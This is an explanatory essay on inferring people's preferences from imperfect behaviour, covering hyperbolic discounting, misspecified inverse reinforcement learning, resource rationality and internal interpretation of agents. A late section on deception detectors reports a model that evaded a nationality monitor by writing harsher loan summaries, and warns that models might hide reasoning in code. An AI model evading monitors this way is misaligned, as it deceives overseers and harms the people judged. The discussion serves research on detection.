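Suppose a woman values a doughnut at 4 units and a salad at 6, but the salad always comes one step later. Psychologists and economists often describe impatience by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward R at a delay of D steps has a present value of

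V = R/(1 + kD),

where k measures how impatient she is. With k = 1, the two lunches compare as follows:

| Steps until the doughnut | Steps until the salad | Value of doughnut | Value of salad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

From a distance she prefers the salad, but at the counter she prefers the doughnut. An agent with an ordinary discount factor γ never switches like this, because each extra step of waiting multiplies both values by γ. At every delay, such an agent prefers the salad if γ is above two thirds and the doughnut if it is below.

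An analyst who sees only the choices at the counter can easily get her preferences backwards. If she chooses noisily with a β of 1, the doughnut's 1-unit lead means she takes it 73 per cent of the time. If the analyst knows β but assumes she doesn't discount, he concludes that the doughnut is worth 1 unit more to her than the salad, when it is worth 2 units less. More data only make him more confident in this conclusion, because the error is always in the same direction.

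*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what they value.

Both examples give priority to the preferences a person has when planning over those the person acts on when giving in. A later section discusses who should decide which preferences count.

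### Inferring the bias and the preference together

The analyst can do better by considering several explanations at once and looking for data that separate them. Suppose he thinks the woman either discounts hyperbolically, with the values above, or doesn't discount and values the doughnut 1 unit more than the salad. Both hypotheses predict that she takes the doughnut 73 per cent of the time at the counter. But if she has to order five steps ahead, the first predicts a salad 55 per cent of the time and the second 27 per cent. If 11 of her 20 advance orders are salads, the data favour the first hypothesis by about 33 to 1.

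This works because he considered only two hypotheses. He could add a third, that she makes no mistakes beyond the noise and enjoys salad more when she has ordered it in advance. With suitable numbers, it would fit her orders exactly as well as the first hypothesis.

Evans and colleagues automated this kind of inference for simulated agents who walk around a small grid of streets looking for lunch. They described each agent by her utilities, her beliefs about which restaurants are open, how noisy her choices are, her discount rate k and her type. The first of the three types doesn't discount. A Naive agent discounts hyperbolically but plans as if her future self will value things as she does now. A Sophisticated agent also discounts hyperbolically, but predicts her own future choices correctly. The program gave every combination of these properties a prior probability and used Bayes' rule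 to update the probabilities on the agent's route.

In one episode, the agent takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. If she wanted the cafe, she would have done better to keep walking, and if she wanted a doughnut, another branch was closer to where she started. If she knows the restaurants, the program infers that she is either very noisy or Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the cafe more than the doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist them.

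In another episode, the agent takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop and eats at the cafe. She may be Sophisticated and avoiding temptation. But if a noodle shop on the way is closed, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. The program keeps both explanations and links her preferences to her beliefs, so a strong liking for noodles is likely only if she thought the shop was open.

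One test uses three episodes, in which the agent eats doughnuts twice and goes to the cafe once. The program gives a 59 per cent probability that she prefers the cafe. A version without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts and has to treat her cafe visit as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. Of 50 people shown the three episodes, 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the cafe. In a separate experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations of the first two episodes, and their three most common kinds of explanation matched the program's three most probable ones. False beliefs and a simple preference ranked above temptation both in people's explanations and in the program's. Temptation ranked lower in the program's because it explains these routes only for a narrow range of utilities.

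The 54 per cent figure has a stated margin of error of 7 points, so it is consistent with an even split. It still shows that people don't simply count meals, since the count was two to one for doughnuts. But agreement with people can't show that the inferences are correct, because people may share the program's assumptions about temptation. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a standard other than human judgement.

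### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

An analyst who accounts for an agent's bias may assume the wrong bias and so infer the wrong preferences. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, works late into the night and still misses the deadline. She probably underestimated how long the work would take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. An analyst who assumes hyperbolic discounting might instead conclude that she enjoys writing all night. An AI that accepted this conclusion and tried to help her might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

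Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated agents with various biases in 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares, and trained a neural network to turn a grid and a reward function into a policy. They could then search for the rewards under which the trained network would produce an agent's observed policy.

To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar grids, and added one of two further assumptions. The first was that the analyst already knows the agent's rewards in some grids, so he can learn her planner there and apply it elsewhere. The second was that she is close to optimal. Under the second assumption, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit her behaviour.

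They scored each method by how much reward a perfect planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Simulated agent | Exact planner, fixed | Network, assumes no mistakes | Network, assumes noise | Network, learns from known rewards | Network, starts near optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | 98 | 87 | 74 | 87 | 89 |
| Naive | 96 | 86 | 74 | 91 | 88 |
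| Short-sighted | 88 | 83 | 77 | 81 | 83 |
| Noisy | 9 | 9 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Noisy and Naive | 48 | 53 | 77 | 99 | 76 |
| Average of all 12 agents | 72 | 67 | 80 | 90 | 86 |

With the same kind of network, learning the planner did better on average than assuming one. But the network was a poor substitute for exact planning. For all six agents without noise, a fixed exact planner that made no attempt to learn the bias beat both learning methods, probably because an agent in these grids who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, however strange her route. The same planner did very badly with most of the noisy agents.

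The initial training on a perfect planner was essential. Without it, acting on the inferred rewards earned only about 3 per cent of the maximum. Yet the network without this training predicted some agents' moves in rearranged grids better than the network with it. For the optimal agent, its accuracy was 72 per cent, compared with 64 per cent. It had found a planner and rewards that together predicted behaviour well, but the rewards were almost useless for helping the agent.

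The tests used simple simulated tasks, and the shared-planner assumption is a strong one for people. Shah and colleagues note that a person may have different habits, and therefore biases, in different kinds of task. Better networks would reduce the error from approximate planning, but the method would still need to know some rewards already or assume that people nearly get what they want.

### How far a wrong model leads the analyst astray

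No model of people's mistakes is exactly right, so it matters how wrong a model can be before its conclusions mislead. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out when an analyst with a wrong model but unlimited data still gets the right answer, whatever the true rewards are.

An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality always finds rewards with the right optimal policies as long as the real agent sometimes tries every action and chooses the best ones most often, whatever form the noise takes. A clumsy player who usually finds the best move meets this condition, but the woman at the counter doesn't, because she chooses the doughnut more often than the salad. If the analyst also wants to rank all the other policies correctly, he can be wrong only about β. An analyst who assumes perfect rationality has no guarantee if the agent departs from it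 in any way.

None of the standard models can guarantee the right optimal policies if the analyst uses the wrong discount factor. The chess player, for example, gets 1 for an evening at home, 2 for an evening at the club and 0 for moving between them, and her discount factor γ is 0.9. If her β is 1, she leaves home for the club 69 per cent of the time and stays at the club 98 per cent. An analyst who knows that moving is worth 0, but thinks that γ is 0.5, would infer rewards of about 0.47 for home and 2.53 for the club. He would then advise her not to give up one evening at the club for three at home, although by her own rewards, ignoring delay, the three evenings are worth 3 and the one is worth 2.

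Skalse and Abate expected a slightly wrong discount factor to do only slight harm, but couldn't test this with their earlier method, which classed two reward functions as either equivalent or not. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the size of the error. They removed potential shaping and other differences that don't affect how a reward function ranks policies, scaled what remained to a standard length, and took half the distance between the results. The measure runs from 0, for reward functions that rank all policies alike, to 1, for exact opposites. They conclude that a very mild error in the behavioural model can lead to a very large error in the inferred rewards.

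This can happen, for example, when a choice is nearly even. If a man would choose tea over coffee 51 per cent of the time, but a small unmodelled habit lowers this to 49 per cent, the analyst infers the opposite preference, which is the largest possible error by their measure. The error hardly matters if the man is nearly indifferent, but he may instead care a great deal and choose very noisily, since his choices determine only the product of β and the difference in value.

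Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, though they also began with a worst case. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard someone pushes a lever, they constructed a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true rewards are very far from the inferred ones. They did this by making the person unusually likely to push with exactly the forces in the data but almost no more likely to push with nearby forces, which is unlikely to be true of real people.

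To exclude such cases, they assumed that choices respond smoothly to rewards, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. The expected error then satisfies

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average error in the behavioural model,

where c measures how strongly the condition holds and the model's error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations the person meets. Under this condition, improving the model lowers the limit on the error in the rewards.

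Hong and colleagues also bounded how much a wrong discount factor adds to the model's error, but the bound is loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, it allows a model error of about 7.3, while guessing uniformly among the actions can't produce an error above log 4, or about 1.4. The case for optimism therefore rests more on their experiments than on the bound.

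In these experiments, Hong and colleagues simulated people who thought they had more control than they did, who were short-sighted, or who were still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Anyone inferring the pad's location on the assumption that the players flew well would therefore get it wrong. The estimates improved as Hong and colleagues brought the assumed model of the players closer to their actual behaviour.

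In each of these tests, the analyst had to find only one unknown number, such as the position of the pad. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, which leaves far more room for error. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, and measure error by the plain distance between reward parameters. Two small reward functions can be close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation and give a simple navigation problem that breaks their smoothness condition. They warn that someone who relied on the bound when the condition failed could make a catastrophic error without knowing it.

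Inferring preferences with a wrong model of the agent's mistakes can be worse than not inferring them at all. In simulations in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), an analyst who treated systematic biases as Boltzmann noise could end up with less accurate beliefs about the rewards than he had before seeing any behaviour. In one example, a short-sighted agent goes to a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further away, and the analyst concludes that the distant reward isn't much better.

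Approximate knowledge of the agent's bias helped a good deal. In many tests, an analyst who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did better than one who assumed the agent's mistakes were random. So did an analyst who knew the agent was short-sighted but mistook a limited planning horizon for a low discount factor, or the reverse.

### Mistakes that make preferences easier to read

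Chan and colleagues' more surprising result is that an agent with a known bias can reveal more about her preferences than a rational one. If the woman choosing lunch were perfectly rational and patient, she would choose the salad at every delay, and an analyst would learn only that she prefers it. Because she discounts hyperbolically, the analyst can look for the delay at which her choice changes. If he knows that k is 1 and finds that she is indifferent when the doughnut is one step away and the salad two, he can infer that the salad is worth one and a half times as much to her as the doughnut.

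Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of departure from rationality in small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. Seven, including optimism, short-sightedness and noise, could make inference more accurate than it was for a rational agent if the analyst knew the bias and its strength. Too much of a bias usually made inference worse.

They found the same pattern in a simulation of a driver merging into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead drove much the same way under all four possible reward functions, so the analyst learned almost nothing from watching her. One who planned three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. Her driving supplied about half the information needed to identify her reward function.

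The experimenters needed simulations because they had to know the true rewards. If they had asked real people for their rewards, they would have needed a theory of how people misreport them, and a mistake in that theory could have gone unnoticed. The same problem affects any attempt to check inferred preferences against people's own accounts.

*Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting the observer choose the situations. It studies a moderator, such as a route-planning service, that privately recommends an action to each of several people and sees what they do. If people always choose their best response, many different utility functions remain possible, however the moderator varies its recommendations. If they sometimes choose other actions that are at least as good for them as the recommended one, the moderator can identify each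 person's utilities, apart from their scale and any part that depends only on what others do. For example, a driver may be happier when other people stay at home, but her choice of route would not show it.

The moderator doesn't need to know β, because it uses only which actions people take, not how often they take them. But it requires that people never switch to an action worse than the recommended one, so the model allows imperfect choices but excludes this ordinary mistake.

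Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, use the full Boltzmann rule for an agent who responds to someone else's policy, such as a poacher who knows how often rangers patrol. They prove that watching responses to a single policy may not be enough to choose a good policy, even with unlimited data. Suppose two poachers can each go out or stay at home, which is worth 0, and rangers patrol half of all nights. A trip is worth 3 to the first poacher, and meeting a patrol lowers that value by 2. For the second, a trip is worth 6, and meeting a patrol lowers that value by 8. A trip is then worth 2 on average to each poacher, so with a β of 1 both go out 88 per cent of the time.

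If the rangers patrol every night, a trip is worth 1 to the first poacher, who goes out 73 per cent of the time, and −2 to the second, who goes out 12 per cent of the time. To find out which man they face, the rangers have to vary their patrols. Bergerault and colleagues give a method for choosing informative policies, and show that the resulting loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as many. Their method solves the problem of too little variety in the data, but still assumes that the poacher's only failing is Boltzmann noise.

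### Inferring how far someone thinks ahead

Many mistakes come from a lack of time or computing power, and Boltzmann noise describes them badly. Suppose a chess player nearly always finds a forced win in two moves but rarely finds one in six. The winning move is worth the same in both positions, so the Boltzmann rule with a single β predicts that she will find it equally often. To fit her results, an analyst would have to assume she cares less about slow wins. If the analyst instead assumes she looks only three moves ahead, he can explain both results and still attribute to her a simple wish to win.

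In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2024) model the agent as running a step-by-step planning procedure that stops after a certain number of steps. They infer this number, the agent's budget, together with the agent's goals. They tested the method on routes, people's descriptions of things to a partner, and moves from human chess games. It predicted behaviour at least as well as Boltzmann models did, and the inferred budgets were related to the chess players' skill.

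An analyst can still confuse a limit on an agent's planning with a goal. A chess player who looks one move ahead and then counts the pieces makes the same moves as one who only wants to capture pieces quickly. Giving her more time may separate the two explanations. If she starts turning down free pawns that lead to trouble later, she probably wanted to win all along. But the analyst has to assume that extra time changes how far ahead she looks and not what she wants.

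### Resource rationality

A budget describes how much someone thinks, but not why she stops there. Resource rationality, which the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), explains it as a good use of limited computation. Of all the mental procedures h that a person could use, she uses the one that maximises

expected utility of the decisions h produces − cost of running h.

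Suppose a win is worth 1 to a chess player and she can look two, four or six moves ahead:

| Moves ahead | Minutes of thought | Chance of winning | Net value at 0.01 a minute | Net value at 0.03 a minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 5 | 60% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 20 | 64% | 0.44 | 0.04 |

She should look four moves ahead if a minute of thought counts 0.01 against her, and two moves ahead if it counts 0.03 against her. She shouldn't look six moves ahead in either case, even though that would win her the most games.

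Boltzmann rationality is itself a special case. Bergerault and colleagues' poacher maximises his expected reward plus 1/β times the entropy, or randomness, of his choices. This is equivalent to maximising expected reward minus a penalty, weighted by 1/β, for departing from uniformly random choice. Following the Boltzmann rule exactly is optimal under that penalty, so whether he counts as making mistakes depends on whether we include the penalty when we evaluate his choices.

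The approach can also explain some systematic biases. Shah and colleagues mention that some researchers see many biases as shortcuts that lead to reasonably good decisions with little effort. For example, the shopper's bid for a $25 keyboard moves a quarter of the way towards a number she has just heard. She may start from that number and halve the remaining distance to $25 with each step of thought. After two steps a quarter of the distance is left, and she does well to stop if a third step would take more effort than it is worth. This explanation predicts that she would adjust further when bidding for a car.

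It also implies that a helper should treat the keyboard as worth $25 to her. But it doesn't settle whether anchoring is a bias or a preference, because it assumes that the keyboard is worth $25 to her whatever number she hears, which was the point in dispute.

In general, a resource-rational explanation needs a goal, a list of the procedures the person could have used, and a penalty for the time or effort each takes. It also needs the problems she usually faces, since a shortcut that works well in ordinary life may fail in a laboratory. The analyst can't infer all of these from her behaviour. If the chess player looks two moves ahead, he can infer that avoiding a minute of thought is worth at least 0.025 of a win to her, but she may find thinking tiring or may not care much about winning. As with β, her choices fix the ratio between her dislike of thinking and the value she places on winning,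 but not either quantity separately.

If the analyst can choose the costs freely, he can make any behaviour resource-rational by assigning zero cost to the procedure the agent used and a very high cost to every other procedure. This works for any goal, including a wish to lose, so it is no more informative than utility functions constructed to fit a policy. He can learn about the agent's preferences this way only if he has separate evidence about the costs, such as how long people take to decide.

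Experiments that vary the prize or the time available can help distinguish a shortcut from a preference, but some changes affect both. If the player keeps knights too often because it saves her thinking, doubling the prize for a win should make her think harder and keep them less often. But she should also keep them less often if she is fond of knights, because a fondness that was worth 0.3 of a win to her is now worth only 0.15. Giving her more time without penalty is a better test, because it should make her rely less on a shortcut but should not affect a fondness. If she still keeps her knights too often, though, the shortcut explanation could still be right, because the habit may be old and unlearning it may take more effort than it is worth to her.

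## What an agent's internal workings can add

Giving a chess player more time may not show whether she keeps her knights out of fondness or habit. Someone who could follow her thinking as well as her moves might be better able to tell. The proof that every reward function is compatible with every policy concerns only behaviour, so the mechanism that produces the behaviour may provide evidence that the behaviour alone does not.

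### Two programs that call the same bet

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a hand of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is one of the 990 pairs he could have, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls his bet, so the better hand takes the money.

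She may want the money and trust the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win a large sum, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each:

| Step | Money program | Love program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the inputs | Alice's cards, the shared cards, Bob's behaviour | The same |
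| Estimate P_win | From Alice's cards and the shared cards | From Bob's behaviour |
| Test P_win | Is it above 0.5? | Is it below 0.5? |
| If yes | Call | Call |
| If no | Fold | Fold |

The money program reads Bob's behaviour but doesn't use it. If all pairs of cards are equally likely, it sets P_win at 989/990 and calls because this is above 0.5. The love program ignores the cards and estimates P_win from Bob's confidence. If its estimate is 0.2, it also calls, because it calls when P_win is below 0.5.

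Armstrong and Mindermann concede that Alice's behaviour in other hands would help to distinguish the money program from the love program. If Bob looked nervous, for example, the money program would still call and the love program would fold. So the example shows that reading a program can replace watching many more hands, but not that the program contains information missing from her complete policy.

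They also raise a difficulty. This reading works only if the variable P_win stands for Alice's chance of winning. Suppose that in the love program it stands for Bob's chance instead. Alice then thinks that a confident Bob is bluffing and has only a 20 per cent chance of winning. She calls when he is likely to lose, as anyone who wanted his money would. The code and her play in every possible hand are the same, but she now wants the opposite.

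An observer could compare P_win with the results of past hands. If Alice usually won when the number was high, it probably stands for her own chance of winning. But that check assumes her estimates are fairly accurate, and she may be a poor judge of confident men. The problem is worse with a real person, because the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

### Degrees of access

In the discussion of Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of a human brain would help. He guessed that it wouldn't, unless we also had a function that took a snapshot of the model and returned the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong answered with a further post, which distinguishes three degrees of access to an agent:

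- Black-box access lets an observer put the agent in any situation and see what it does. He can learn its whole policy this way.
- White-box access lets him follow the algorithm as well, but without labels, as if someone had replaced every name in Alice's program with a random string.
- Structured white-box access also tells him what each part does or means, for example which part holds her beliefs.

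Knowing an agent's complete policy doesn't reveal its algorithm, because many algorithms produce the same policy, if only because a programmer can always add a calculation that doesn't affect the output. Knowing the algorithm doesn't settle which parts are beliefs and which are preferences either, because many sets of labels fit the same algorithm. In the money program, no line mentions money. The only trace of what Alice wants is the word "above" in the test, so a natural labelling calls the estimate her belief and the test her preference. But we could also label the whole program "action selector" and say that her beliefs and preferences merely pass the inputs along to it. This is the indifferent planner again, and it is simpler to describe than the natural labelling because it doesn't require dividing the program into parts.

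We could rule out such labellings by requiring, for example, that new observations change beliefs faster than they change preferences. This requirement is sensible, but it comes from our idea of what a preference is, not from the code.

### An explicit objective in a chess engine

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that we have to study how bounded systems think to find their goals. Utility functions can describe practically any behaviour. The intentional stance works well when we already know what goals a system is likely to have, but we know much less about a neural network with a trillion parameters than about an animal. In his view, neither approach accounts for a system that tries to achieve something without taking the best actions to achieve it. Ngo also distinguishes an agent's own goals from what evolution or its designers selected it to do. Insects, for example, help run complex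 societies without understanding that they do.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed defining an optimiser by its internal mechanism. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents.

A simple chess engine meets this definition. Suppose it looks three moves ahead and scores each position by the total value of its own pieces (9 for a queen, 3 for a knight and so on) minus the total value of its opponent's. If it has to choose between winning a queen and starting a forced checkmate that takes five moves, it wins the queen. That is the right choice by its explicit objective, but its programmers would call it a mistake, because they used the piece count only as a stand-in for the chance of winning.

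The rest of the code can show which description is better. Suppose the engine counts pieces only where its search stops before the end of the game, and scores finished games by the result alone. If it could search five moves ahead, it would play the checkmate, and if it could search every game to the end, it would never count pieces. Another engine might also add the piece count to the score of finished games, and would then keep preferring wins with more pieces left, however far it searched. The two engines could easily make the same moves at a depth of three.

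We could in principle apply the same test to the chess player with the knights. If she adds the extra 0.3 of a win for keeping a knight only when she is guessing about unfinished games, it looks like an overestimate. If she would also rather win with her knights on the board than without them, it looks like fondness. Her policy may not contain this information, because it covers only what she does with the thinking ability she has, but her mechanism may show what she would do with more. We still need to assume that what she would do with more thought is a better guide to what she wants than what she does now.

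Ngo points out two weaknesses in the definition. It is unclear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. The definition also groups a process that makes one small improvement after another with a person who plans. Ngo suggests judging goal-directedness by the degree to which a system understands that it is part of the world, considers long plans, chooses them by their outcomes, takes distant effects into account, acts as a unified whole and adapts its plans. A route planner that avoids traffic jams has a little goal-directedness, and a calculator probably has none.

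### Agents with nothing to find

A system can behave as if it had a goal even if no part of it represents one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the extreme case of replacing a language model with a table that stores its reply to every question. The replies may include lies that seem to serve a purpose, but knowing where the table stores them wouldn't help anyone predict the next lie. Nobody could build the complete table, because even for GPT-3, a model from 2020, it would need far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

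Smith and colleagues' more realistic case is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line of attack for another. An opponent can benefit from treating this as a habit. But the program may have no part that represents discovered attacks, because its search for good moves may produce each one separately. Smith and colleagues use the example to show that a regular pattern in behaviour need not have a single internal cause. They don't think language models work in exactly this way.

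The table isn't an optimiser by Hubinger's definition, since it doesn't search. Smith and colleagues follow Dennett's view that a system can have a belief without representing it explicitly. An observer who finds no objective inside an agent therefore can't conclude that it has no goal.

### Assigning beliefs to internal states

Another approach is to look for a meaning we can give the agent's internal states that fits the way they change, even if the agent contains no labelled belief or objective. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) start from a machine whose internal state changes, perhaps partly at random, as inputs arrive. An interpretation map ψ assigns each state a belief, which consists of a probability for each hypothesis about a hidden world. The observer also supplies a model of how that world produces the machine's inputs.

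The beliefs have to change as Bayes' rule requires. In the simplest case the hidden fact never changes, and φ(s | h) is the probability of input s if hypothesis h is true. If the machine can go from state y to state y′ on receiving s, then

ψ(h | y′) = φ(s | h)ψ(h | y) / Σ φ(s | k)ψ(k | y),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses k. The condition doesn't apply to inputs that the machine, so interpreted, considers impossible. After one of those, any belief is allowed.

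Virgo and colleagues give the example of a machine that receives two kinds of input, which we can call heads and tails, and stores only the difference between how many of each it has received. We can interpret the machine as working out which of two biased coins produces the inputs. If one coin lands heads two thirds of the time and the other one third, each head doubles the odds in favour of the first coin and each tail halves them. If the coins instead land heads three quarters and one quarter of the time, each input changes the odds by a factor of three.

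| Heads minus tails | Belief in the first coin (2/3 against 1/3) | Belief in the first coin (3/4 against 1/4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2 | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 89% | 96% |

Both columns satisfy the condition, but many other interpretations don't. Suppose we interpret the machine as comparing a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time with a fair one. One head and one tail should multiply the odds in favour of the biased coin by (0.9 × 0.1)/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.36. But after one head and one tail the machine is back in its starting state, so its belief can't have changed. The same argument rules out every pair of different coins except mirror images, such as 0.9 and 0.1.

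The machine's internal dynamics rule out many interpretations but still leave infinitely many. We can choose any pair of mirror-image coins and any starting odds, and the hidden fact needn't concern a coin at all. Every machine also has a trivial interpretation, in which it never learns anything. Virgo and colleagues say that the internal dynamics alone can't determine which interpretation is correct, though a wider context might, such as knowing what a designer intended. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) also holds that the choice of map "belongs to the observer and not to the system itself".

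Noise causes a different problem, because for machines with discrete states the condition depends only on which changes of state are possible, not on how likely they are. Suppose a machine has a one in a billion chance, whatever the input, of jumping to any of its states. Every state can then follow every input, so all of them have to be assigned the same belief, and only trivial interpretations remain. This makes the condition hard to apply to brains, where small random disturbances are hard to exclude. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate reasoning, which would suit imperfect agents better.

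### Adding a goal

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend the approach to goals. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the state of the world directly. The observer now also supplies a reward function. The machine's beliefs must still follow Bayes' rule, and its action in every state must be the best one given those beliefs and rewards. This method uses a system's internal states too, whereas teleo-environments are interpretations of its outward behaviour alone.

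Their worked example is a machine whose internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, which they interpret as its probability that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. It produces output 1 if m is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. At m = 0.10 it therefore produces output 1. If it next receives input 1, m rises to 0.23, and if it receives input 2, m rises to 0.64. Bayes' rule gives the same numbers. The rewards they list are:

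| | World in state 1 | World in state 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output 1 | 4 | −4 |
| Output 2 | 0 | −3 |

These rewards seem to have the wrong sign. When m is 1, the machine chooses output 2 and gets 0, although output 1 would bring 4 and nothing later makes up for the difference. The decision problem comes from a 1978 paper by E. J. Sondik with "Discounted Costs" in its title, and the machine's choices make sense if it is minimizing these numbers. The slip doesn't affect Biehl and Virgo's definition, but it shows what the assumption of rationality contributes. The machine never observes the rewards, and we can tell that the sign is wrong only by assuming that the machine does what is best for it.

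That assumption also limits what the method can say about imperfect agents, because it excludes ordinary mistakes in reasoning as well as the anti-rational interpretation. The machine's beliefs may be false, since Biehl and Virgo require them only to be consistent, but it has to draw the right conclusions from them. A chess player who overrates her knights would therefore be interpreted as fond of them or as misinformed about how often they win, or she would have no interpretation at all. The method also doesn't identify a unique goal, since the usual ambiguities of scale, zero point and potential shaping remain.

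Biehl and Virgo say they chose exact updating and optimal action to make the definition precise, not because they think living things work that way. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) later connected interpretation maps to the principle from control theory that a successful controller has to contain a model of what it is dealing with.

### Looking inside trained networks

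Someone with white-box access to a trained neural network can read every number in it, but the network's parts aren't labelled with what they represent. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise some property, such as whether a statement is a lie, from the network's internal activity. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined whether such methods could detect an AI system that deceives people to achieve something. Their main objection is that researchers need examples they already know to be deceptive to train or test a detector. To label those examples, they have to know what the system believes and wants.

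Smith and colleagues discuss a model that earlier researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor missed. The model may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have acquired a reflex for describing some people harshly. Smith and colleagues thought the reflex more likely, because the training task was so narrow, but said that finding out would take further investigation. A probe that recognised the harsh summaries wouldn't show which explanation was right, because it could be responding to either a plan or a reflex.

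We can usually work out an animal's beliefs from its behavior by assuming that it wants food, safety or a mate. This is harder with a language model because we are unsure of both its beliefs and its wants. Its beliefs also shift with the wording of a prompt, and it may treat a described situation as role-play. In conversation, its statements are its only actions, so we can't compare what it says with what it does.

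Researchers have tried to get round this by training a model on invented documents in which some false claim is true, then looking for that belief inside the model. Smith and colleagues had hoped that this would provide known examples, but a study they cite found that the training doesn't always implant the belief, especially if the claim is implausible. To check whether it has worked, researchers need the same methods as for any other model. In a more promising variant, they plant a belief that affects what the model does, such as a belief about the user's gender, and train the model not to reveal it. The model's other behaviour then provides some evidence that the belief is there.

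For the models of 2025, written reasoning was often the best evidence. Smith and colleagues report that the most sophisticated deception they knew of still depended on the model writing out its plan. They warn that a more capable model could plan without writing anything down, or write in a code its monitors can't read.

### Brains that reuse their parts

Even a perfect map of a human brain might not divide neatly into beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong describes an optimistic possibility in which an algorithm can find the right divisions from a few labelled examples, such as "this case of anchoring is a bias". The algorithm could then make proper use of psychology papers and novels, which it might otherwise treat only as more human behaviour to predict.

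The categories may overlap too much for this to work. The brain often uses the same machinery for different purposes. For example, moral judgements about purity draw on part of the emotion of disgust. Some biases may also resemble preferences more than other biases. Armstrong thinks anchoring is formally very close to a matter of taste, and quite unlike hindsight bias, which makes past events seem more predictable than they were. An algorithm that learned from a few examples might then classify familiar cases correctly but make serious mistakes on others. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't help an image classifier trained on wrongly labelled pictures.

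People can interpret one another, so Armstrong also considers finding the mechanism in the brain that does this and copying it. If the mechanism is a distinct part of the brain, a few examples might be enough to find it. If it is mixed up with the rest of the brain, we would need a theory of how people understand minds to recognise it, and we were hoping to get that theory from the mechanism.

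## Rules for deciding what counts as a mistake

People routinely identify each other's mistakes without a theory of how they do it, and they often agree. If a shopper bids more for a keyboard after hearing a high random number, hardly anyone thinks she prefers to pay prices close to random numbers. That preference would explain her bids as well as a bias would, so people who agree that she is biased must share an assumption that they didn't get from watching her.

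Armstrong calls this kind of assumption normative. He defines it in the forum post *Normative assumptions* as one that distinguishes between two planner-reward pairs that lead to the same policy. An example is "hearing a random number doesn't change what a keyboard is worth", which works like extra evidence against the taste. Since no observation could have supplied it, Armstrong treats such assumptions as part of the definition of the reward function, rather than as clues to one that already existed.

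### Regret

One candidate rule is to assume that regret shows what people want. Armstrong tests this with the example of a man who receives either a sword or an iPhone, with equal probability. The man always says he is happy after getting the sword and unhappy after getting the phone. His behaviour alone doesn't reveal which he values more, because he can't influence which gift he gets and his remarks might just be sounds he likes to make in those circumstances.

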